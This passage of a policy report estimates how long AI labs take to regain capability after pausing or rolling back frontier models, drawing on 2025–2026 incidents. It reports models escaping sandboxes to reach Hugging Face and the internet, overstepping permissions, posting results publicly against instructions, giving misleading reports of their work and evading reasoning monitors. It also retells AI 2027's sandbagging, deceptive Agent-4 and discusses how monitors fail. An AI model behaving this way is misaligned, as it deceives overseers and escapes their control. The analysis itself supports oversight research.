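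Small differences in score also change the lag considerably. Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5. Epoch AI's margins of error are several points wide, so Kimi K2.5 could reasonably count as a match, which would cut the lag from eight months to less than six.

Public tests may also make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version of an open model. But a measured lag of four months could really be seven or eight.

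### The lag in cyber skills

Hacking ability is a likely reason for withdrawing a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in this area in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026. It estimated that they trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

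The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. On one network, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

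A lab can match a model's score on short tests before it matches the model's reliability on long jobs, so a lab rebuilding a withdrawn model might regain individual hacking skills weeks or months before it could chain them into a full attack. AISI treats its long-attack results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

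Lags tend to look shorter than they are because researchers can measure them only for capabilities that a rival has already matched. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the larger jumps in cyber ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Later results are less favourable to open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint tests by AISI and its US counterpart, in which Moonshot's newer model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in Chrome's code. In an October *Data Insights* entry, Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index.

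### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of catching up involves reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full version in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and coding. This was just over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version.

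DeepSeek's two large RL runs took about 12 days, less than a tenth of the four months. The rest went to finding a method that worked, testing it on a 30-billion-parameter model, preparing data and finishing the base model. Some of this work had probably begun before OpenAI released anything. OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek had to develop its own. A lab that rolled back but kept its training method and base model would need to repeat little more than the 12 days of training.

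The models matched on mathematics and coding tests but may not have been equally capable overall. On Epoch AI's broader index, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

### From a rival's lag to a lab's own recovery

The lag between companies should usually be longer than a lab's own recovery from a rollback of similar size. But the lag doesn't include the work a rival did before the leader's release. When OpenAI released GPT-5, Moonshot already had strong models and was working on better ones. A rival that is four months behind may therefore have needed much longer than four months to make the same progress.

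The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised the score by about 8 points, the same as the average gap between open and closed models, but it took OpenAI eight and a half months and included a newly pretrained base. A lab that went back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5 and moved at its original speed would need another eight and a half months to catch up.

A lab that has reverted to an earlier model should be able to move much faster than its rivals, because it knows which methods worked. Rivals have to find those methods themselves or wait until someone publishes them, and the DeepSeek case suggests that this takes far longer than the reinforcement learning itself. Many rivals also have fewer chips, a limit the lab would not face if it kept its own. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

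In other ways, the lag looks too short as an estimate of recovery time. A rival can learn from the leader's released model, for example by training on its answers. Much of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning data was reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, an open model. But a lab that has rolled back can do the same with its saved outputs, and it has more of them than any rival, including internal reasoning and records of work that customers never saw. If the lab doesn't trust those outputs enough to train on them, only its rivals have this advantage.

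Saved outputs may be especially valuable for regaining hacking skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. Closed models often refuse advanced hacking requests, so rivals can collect few good examples, while a lab's own security tests would have produced many.

Release dates can also understate the time a rival needed. Epoch AI's data give December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3, but the version Epoch tested came out in April 2025. An open model released that August would be four months behind counting from April, or eight counting from December. Rivals also test their models before release, which makes their lag look longer and offsets some of this effect.

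The four to eight months that rival labs take to catch up is probably an upper estimate for a lab that goes back one generation with its methods, data and chips intact. The training records point to seven weeks to four months for the same rollback, and they are closer to that lab's situation. The rivals' lag is a better guide if the lab has discarded its methods as well, because it then has to search for them much as a rival would, though its staff remember part of the answer. That lab could need six months or more.

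Lags between companies are weak evidence about shallower rollbacks, because rivals usually begin from different base models. INTELLECT-3 is an exception. Its developers started from Z.ai's published base for GLM-4.5-Air and did their own fine-tuning and RL without Z.ai's private recipe. Within two months, their model beat Z.ai's version on all six benchmarks they reported. Z.ai would presumably have needed less time to repeat post-training it had already done, so two months is a reasonable upper estimate for a lab that loses all its post-training on a model of that size. The benchmarks mostly covered mathematics, coding and science questions, though, and the team expected large further gains on complex agent tasks, which are the work a lab would most want from an AI researcher.

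## Pauses and withdrawn models at AI companies, 2025–2026

Training records and rivals' progress are indirect evidence about rollbacks, because the developers involved had not given up a model they already had. AI companies have withdrawn models or paused work on them over safety concerns several times since April 2025. In one case, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The other cases show how long a company takes to decide that it can continue with a model it has kept.

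| Date | What stopped | What the company kept | Duration | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's latest update to GPT-4o | The previous version | About a day to switch back | The previous version returned to service |
| Disclosed July 2026 | Staff access to OpenAI's long-horizon model | The model | Not published | Limited access, after more training and with new monitoring |
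| Disclosed 18 August 2026 | RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | The models, and smaller-scale training | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The plan and the starting model | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Disclosed 31 August 2026 | Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | The models | Several weeks | – |
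| 20 September 2026 | RL and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | The models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
| 28 September 2026 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The underlying model, for further training | 50 days until the next Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. The company said a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the problem.

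This was a true rollback, but a very shallow one. It took only a day because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could serve it again. That day doesn't count as a recovery time, and OpenAI had little to recover because the update had changed the model's manner much more than its abilities.

Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5, after launching it in June 2026, was a pause and not a rollback.

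### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI paused access to the internal model it described in July 2026 after the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task during limited use by staff. The company's existing tests had not caught this behavior. About two months before describing the model, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

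OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it also trained them to remember, which made them more likely to stay within their limits. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity.

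OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its post of 20 July. It has not published when the pause began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it lasted. This was closer to a recovery than a simple pause, because staff got back a retrained model. But OpenAI continued training from the weights it already had, which should take much less training than restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

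A method that the model found also remained available despite the pause. While working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly, the model found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Staff had told it to report only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted the method on the competition's public page. OpenAI soon closed the post, but several competitors had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Even if OpenAI had deleted the model that week, the company and its rivals could still have used the method.

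### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on any task where the model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work one item at a time. Some of it resumed under the new controls, and some had to wait for further changes.

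On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, its largest new model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber skills in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what the company must do when a model becomes dangerous. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and describes this as possibly the first such commitment by a leading AI company over cyber risk.

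OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of what the company paused. OpenAI had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to secure and attack its own training environments and extend its monitoring. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. Many other jobs involving Astra or cyber skills also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

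Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI had paused its long-horizon model earlier, but that pause restricted the model's use, whereas the August measures also stopped training. Much of the company's work continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but that neither was stopping.

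OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, ten days after its post. The length of the hold is unknown because the company didn't publish the run's planned start date. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. The large run probably contributed little to the released model, since it had restarted only six days earlier.

The results of the pause looked good at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and some of the improvement may have come from training done before the pause.

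The new safeguards will also slow later training a little. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' computation, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. In the earlier example, 5 days of the 20-day RL stage were serial. If the other 15 days consisted entirely of monitored work and the lab had no spare chips, the stage would take 23 days.

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network or a software project, where a model attempts training tasks. Pausing some environments interrupts training much less than stopping RL altogether,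 because a lab can keep training a model on mathematics, for example, while it repairs the environments that teach it to use networks.

### The 11-day pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company contained the incident and suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement of 23 October quoted by ANI.

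OpenAI spent the pause mainly on testing security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. While its most capable models were on hold, OpenAI still had agents capable enough to find these flaws.

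Outsiders have only partly checked the result. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

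OpenAI resumed training without internet access. Agents learning to browse the web or install software without live access have to practise on saved copies of web pages and software. These copies take time to build, and if they are poor imitations, the model may learn the skill less well. OpenAI hasn't published how much this slowed its training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tried to use outside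 tools when doing so could create a safety risk (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

The model was better than its predecessor in other respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it gave up less often when a task became hard, and she described the decision as a trade-off. The model's persistence and its overreach may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more chances to overreach, as OpenAI had found with its long-horizon model. If both came from the same training, OpenAI could not go back to a checkpoint from before the fault without losing some of the improvement.

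GPT-6 Astra did very well on OpenAI's test of staying within limits, but only weeks later the company's next version fell short on the same quality. This suggests that a lab has to test for a fault after every round of training, even if it has already fixed it once.

Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, so for them the decision had much the same effect as a rollback. OpenAI had nothing to rebuild, since it planned to keep refining the shelved model, though it presumably couldn't do any RL on that model until the pause ended on 1 October.

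OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 and 47 days after training resumed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects, alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Astra as the replacement for the scrapped update, but it is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 further or started from another checkpoint.

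The timing fits further post-training better than a new base model. By the earlier estimates, a large lab would take about two to eight weeks to repeat all of a model's post-training, and 47 days is just under seven weeks. Repeating a whole generation would take at least seven weeks, leaving no time for testing. However, OpenAI could have started on GPT-6.2 before it shelved GPT-6.1, so both remain possible.

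It is also uncertain whether GPT-6.2 matches GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it replaced. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't run the two side by side, but they can compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which stayed in service. The figures below are OpenAI's own, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
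|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks with several steps) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| GDPval v2 (projects in consulting, finance and design) | 6.2 points higher, with 22% fewer tokens written |
| Standard price per token for developers | 20% lower |

GPT-6.2 is therefore more capable and cheaper per task than the model OpenAI fell back on. GPT-6.1 was probably between the two in capability, since companies don't usually plan to release an update that is worse than their current model, and GPT-6.2 is unlikely to be much weaker than a version shelved seven weeks earlier. If so, OpenAI had regained a releasable model about as capable as GPT-6.1 by 17 November at the latest. Reliability is harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts in a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, but there is no public figure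 for GPT-6.1.

According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Misleading reports were among the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Seven weeks seem to have been enough to produce a model that met OpenAI's standard for release, but the problem with honest reporting remained to some degree.

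GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's Preparedness Framework. This category covers how much a model can contribute to AI research, so OpenAI would probably lose more research help by reverting from GPT-6.2 than it would have by reverting from that model's predecessors.

### Resuming work and regaining a capability

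These durations show how soon a company resumes work. During the pauses, the model stayed unchanged on OpenAI's servers while the company found and fixed security flaws and built monitoring. The 11-day pause would have been no longer if the model had been ten times as expensive to train. After a rollback to an earlier model, the lab would have to make the same repairs and then retrain.

Whether repairs and retraining can overlap depends on what went wrong. In August and September, the fault lay partly in the training environments, so OpenAI had to secure them before it could safely do more RL there. If a lab in that position had also deleted its latest RL, it would have needed 11 to 14 days for repairs, going by OpenAI's pauses, and then one to four weeks for retraining, or about two and a half to six weeks in total. If the fault lay only in a reward signal, as it may have with GPT-4o, the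 lab could start retraining as soon as it had removed the signal.

A pause also delays a lab by slightly less than the pause's length, because the lab's methods and chips keep improving during it. If efficiency triples each year and computing capacity doubles every six months, a two-week wait leaves the lab with about 10% more effective compute. The 20-day RL stage would then take a little under 19 days, and the lab would finish about 13 days later than planned instead of 14.

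The seven weeks between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 are the closest thing to a recovery time, but an actual recovery could take more or less time. A lab that had deleted its model's weights could take longer because, unlike OpenAI, it could not train the shelved model further. A lab that only wanted its AI researcher back for its own staff could finish sooner, because the seven weeks included preparation for a commercial launch as well as safety testing, and it could skip the launch work.

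No company in these cases reported deleting a frontier model and building it again, so the cases provide no direct measurement of how long that takes. Companies have good reasons to keep a faulty model. OpenAI could test its new safeguards on the long-horizon model only because it had kept the model, and staff need access to a model to study why it deceives users.

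## Whether the delay is long enough to improve safety

A rollback does little for safety unless the lab can find the fault, change the training that caused it, and test the new model well before the lab regains the dangerous capability. By the earlier estimates, a large lab could repeat its latest RL in one to four weeks, all its post-training in two to eight weeks, and a whole model generation in seven weeks to four months. Whether that is long enough depends partly on how early in retraining the lab needs to know what went wrong.

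### The time that safety work takes

Finding a fault can take days or months. OpenAI named a probable cause of GPT-4o's flattery within about a week, but its models' habit of mentioning goblins lasted through several versions before anyone found the cause. Repairs can also be slow. Four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still had many jobs on hold and had not published its technical report.

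How long testing takes depends on how rare the fault is. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000, a lab needs about 3,000 test tasks with no failures. It can run these on many copies of the model at once, so even if each task takes a day, the full set might take only a day or two. Staff then have to read the suspicious cases and decide whether the tests resemble real work closely enough. OpenAI's tests had missed the failures of its long-horizon model, so the company had to write new tests first.

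A lab that undoes only its latest RL has to diagnose the fault before retraining or risk repeating it, because that RL is the most likely source. If the fault came from post-training, a lab that goes back a whole generation can start pretraining immediately and investigate during the run. In the earlier worked example, it would have between five weeks and three months to find the cause. That would have been long enough for the most urgent of OpenAI's repairs in August, but perhaps not for a search as long as the one for the goblins.

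A lab could get the same time by pausing, without giving up any weights. However, it could end a pause at any time, whereas it can't retrain a model faster than the chips allow. This guaranteed delay is most useful to a lab under pressure to hurry. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, but a company that believes this could still end a pause too early.

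### The case for a rollback

A rollback immediately stops a suspect model from doing more research. If the model had been sabotaging its work, each extra week of using it would add code, data and experiments for staff to check. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who take less part in AI research may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. A few months with a weaker model would return some of the research to them.

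Older models are often easier to oversee. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to supervise, and OpenAI's rules reflect a similar concern. Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's tool use, but it requires the new monitoring only in RL training and evaluations for models at the level of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lab staff also have months of records of how an older model behaves in real use.

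Withdrawing a model frees the chips that ran it, and much safety work can make good use of them. A lab with four possible causes for a fault could train four copies of the older model at once, leaving a different suspect dataset or reward out of each. If only one was responsible, the lab would find it in the time of one run. But the lab would have to keep these chips out of the rerun.

The best reason to prefer a rollback over a pause is that some faults may be hard to train out of an existing model. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a model that has learned to look good to its trainers while keeping other goals. Further safety training might change how it behaves in front of them without changing those goals. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, most of the knowledge that researchers tried to remove was still in the weights.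 Those experiments concerned facts, so they are only indirect evidence about goals. A lab that starts from a checkpoint made before the fault appeared does not have to remove it, and can also choose a design that is easier to monitor.

### The case against a rollback

Repeating the same training is likely to reproduce the fault. If the lab keeps retraining without changes until a model passes its tests, it may only be selecting a model whose fault the tests miss. The illustration below assumes that each attempt is independent and that the tests never reject a model without the fault.

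| What the lab improves | Chance that a rebuilt model has the fault | Chance that the tests catch it | Chance that a model which passes has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 17% |
| Training | 25% | 80% | 6% |
| Tests | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 95% | 2% |

With no improvements, a model that passes still has about a one in six chance of being faulty. In reality the attempts would not be independent, since repeated training tends to produce similar faults and the tests would keep missing them, so the first row is probably too optimistic. A lab gains more from improving its training and tests than from the extra weeks alone.

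An earlier checkpoint may already have the fault. The Next Web reports that Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes act against what the company intended. If the cause is a method the lab has used for several generations, going back one generation gives it a milder version of the same problem. Reverting may still help if the older model is worse at hiding what it does.

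Deleting the withdrawn model makes the delay harder to cancel, but staff may need the model to study its fault. An outside custodian could instead hold the only copy and let researchers study it there, so the lab could not go back to the model whenever it wanted.

Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its closest competitor. If it spends a month on repairs and then one to four weeks repeating its latest RL, it will use up most or all of its lead. Rebuilding a whole generation could take twice as long as its lead. The competitor would then have the most capable model in the world, and it may be less careful. The lab can reduce this danger by publishing what it found, because a rival with similar training methods may have the same fault and not know it. But this works only if the rival believes the warning and acts on it.

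Faster research shortens the delay as well. AI would also speed up safety work, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose the work takes eight weeks, including two weeks of reading and decisions that only people can do. If AI did the rest ten times faster, the total would fall to about two and a half weeks. The lab would have ample time to finish that work before regaining the capability if pretraining takes a month or more. If it had shortened its training runs to a week, it could regain the capability before the safety work was finished.

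### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent, withdraws its best model. The story illustrates how the arguments above might work together, but its authors chose every number in it, so it isn't evidence about how long a real recovery would take.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research by September 2027, running as 300,000 copies that each think about 50 times as fast as a person. Researchers find that when they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception. The evidence is inconclusive, and OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind.

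After the concerns leak to the press, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but it locks the memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate and hires several dozen outside experts, making the company's alignment team five times as large. Once the team has caught the copies lying, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, including Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3.

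The older models help build Safer-1, the weaker replacement that reasons in English. OpenBrain avoids training it to make that reasoning look good, so that the text stays accurate. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same environment, but people can read its plans before it acts on them.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Uses Agent-4 | Two months behind |
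| October 2027 | Shuts down Agent-4, trains Safer-1 (20-fold) | Catching up |
| December 2027 | Has lost its lead | About level |
| January 2028 | Has Safer-2, better than Safer-1 and aligned | About level |
| February 2028 | Has Safer-3 (200-fold) | Slightly behind (150-fold) |

OpenBrain's two-month lead lasts about two months. The company passes its old 70-fold research speed by February 2028 at the latest, about four months after the shutdown. It may have done so a month earlier, but the story gives no figure for Safer-2.

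OpenBrain survives losing its lead because the government intervenes. In November 2027, the US president uses a wartime production law to shut down the advanced projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February, American cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by 40%, so it makes only about five weeks of progress in two months. These measures protect OpenBrain while it recovers, but they don't lengthen the recovery, and the extra chips probably shorten it.

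In the scenario, hundreds of alignment researchers join the repair, and within about a month they use Safer-1 to develop a new training method. They try many versions and read each model's reasoning to see which goals it has learned. At 20 times human speed, that month is equivalent to 20 months of ordinary research. At the twofold speed-up that a real lab might have in 2026, the same work would take about ten months, longer than any of the recovery times estimated earlier. However, a real lab might have an easier fault to repair, and it could limit the danger through monitoring while it worked.

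The authors partly assumed the story's good outcome. They started from the same crisis as in their other ending and wrote what they thought most likely to leave humans in control. They say that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they don't recommend it as a plan. If OpenBrain had failed to find a better training method, the story would have ended with a rival that had caught up and another misaligned model.

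Safer-3, a later model, weakens the case for rollback further. It uses an advanced design similar to Agent-4's, and people can no longer follow its reasoning directly and depend on Safer-2 to interpret it. Within about four months, OpenBrain has therefore brought back much of what it gave up, although it now has a trusted model to monitor the new one.

### Measures that lengthen recovery

A lab or government that wants a longer delay can limit the computing power available for retraining. In the worked example, a lab would need 117 days to repeat the 90-day run with half the original compute, and about 223 days with a quarter. The limit has to cover the whole company, or the lab could move chips from other work to the rerun.

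A lab can't get around a limit on the total computation in any single training run by training for longer. If the limit were a quarter of what the original run used, the lab could not match the original model until its methods became four times as efficient. This would take about 15 months from the date of the original recipe if efficiency tripled each year, or about seven months if it rose tenfold each year. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly to keep the delay from shrinking.

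Halting RL is easier to arrange, and OpenAI has done it twice. The lab can keep pretraining, serving customers and investigating. If it has rolled back its latest RL, each day of the halt delays recovery by almost a day. But the halt also needs to cover close substitutes, because the lab could still recover much of the lost skill by fine-tuning on saved answers.

Setting a method aside also slows recovery, and it is the only one of these measures that directly changes what kind of model the lab gets back. In *AI 2027*, the abandoned method lets models reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. *AI 2027* estimates that each step could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token, so a lab that gives the method up loses a lot of capability. The delay could last for years if nobody returned to the method. The rediscovery formula doesn't apply here, because it covers only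 methods a lab has lost and the staff still know how this one works. A company under pressure could bring it back with one decision and a new training run.

A lab is more likely to keep any of these limits if its rivals accept them too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

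A rollback would be much more useful under the plan, because rivals would be working under the same limits and the lab would not fall behind. It could spend a year on a repair, and other companies could learn from the published results. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade in which developers solve alignment and keep the process reversible. They note that the slowdown is only relative, since the economy would still roughly double each year.

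Enforcement is the main difficulty. Each country's newest data centres would be located where the other could attack them, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) objects that this threat works only if the other side notices the violation quickly. With highly automated research, a cheater might need only a few days to finish an intelligence explosion, or at least to get partway through one. It could then copy out its weights and new methods just before the attack and have a head start when everyone began rebuilding. Forethought adds that a cheater could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for gaps in the monitoring, and proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with that.

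Critics also worry that chips and knowledge would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so a race that started after the agreement collapsed could be much faster than one today. Labs that had reverted to earlier models could then regain the lost capabilities very quickly.

No such agreement exists, but there is support for preparing one. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

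### Company commitments and rules for resuming

Company policies provide much weaker limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six companies did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The policies mostly concern what a lab does when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, and few cover what the lab would do after finding that an existing model deceives its users.

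| Policy | What triggers action | What the company would do | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | It can't provide the required safeguards, even temporary ones | Replace the released model with a less capable one, or delete weights it can't secure | Once its safeguards meet the required standard |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A model in development reaches the Critical level | Halt further development | Once it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
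| Meta | It can't reduce a critical risk | Stop development | – |

Anthropic's earlier policy came closest to requiring a rollback. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force when METR made its comparison, Anthropic would withdraw a released model if it couldn't prevent misuse, and offer one below the dangerous capability level instead. If it couldn't protect the model's weights from theft, it would delete them. It also promised to stop training models of similar or greater capability until its security was good enough, so it could not start the rerun immediately. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely because it thought temporary safeguards would usually be enough.

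Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, a lab only two months ahead, as OpenBrain was, might not have slowed down. The rule makes sense if one company's pause merely lets another take the lead. But it also makes the company least likely to pause when competition is closest, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners.

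OpenAI's policy is weak in a different way, because the company writes its own standard for resuming development and can do so after a halt begins. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model without first publishing a figure for how many bad actions its new safeguards could miss. Those safeguards were also deliberately switched off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so passing a check in one setting had not made the company's models safe in another.

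OpenAI's policy also did not cover the dangers in some of the recent cases. METR lists three categories in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it gave deceptive reports and exceeded its permissions, which are not on that list. Google DeepMind's policy did include misalignment. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its framework and to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

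In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), has since called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He also pledged that the company would slow or stop development or deployment that it couldn't make safe, but didn't specify how it would decide when to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with legal requirements, covers models it has released and only some risks from models it uses internally. A lab may never release its most capable research model, so a rollback could involve a model that such rules barely cover.

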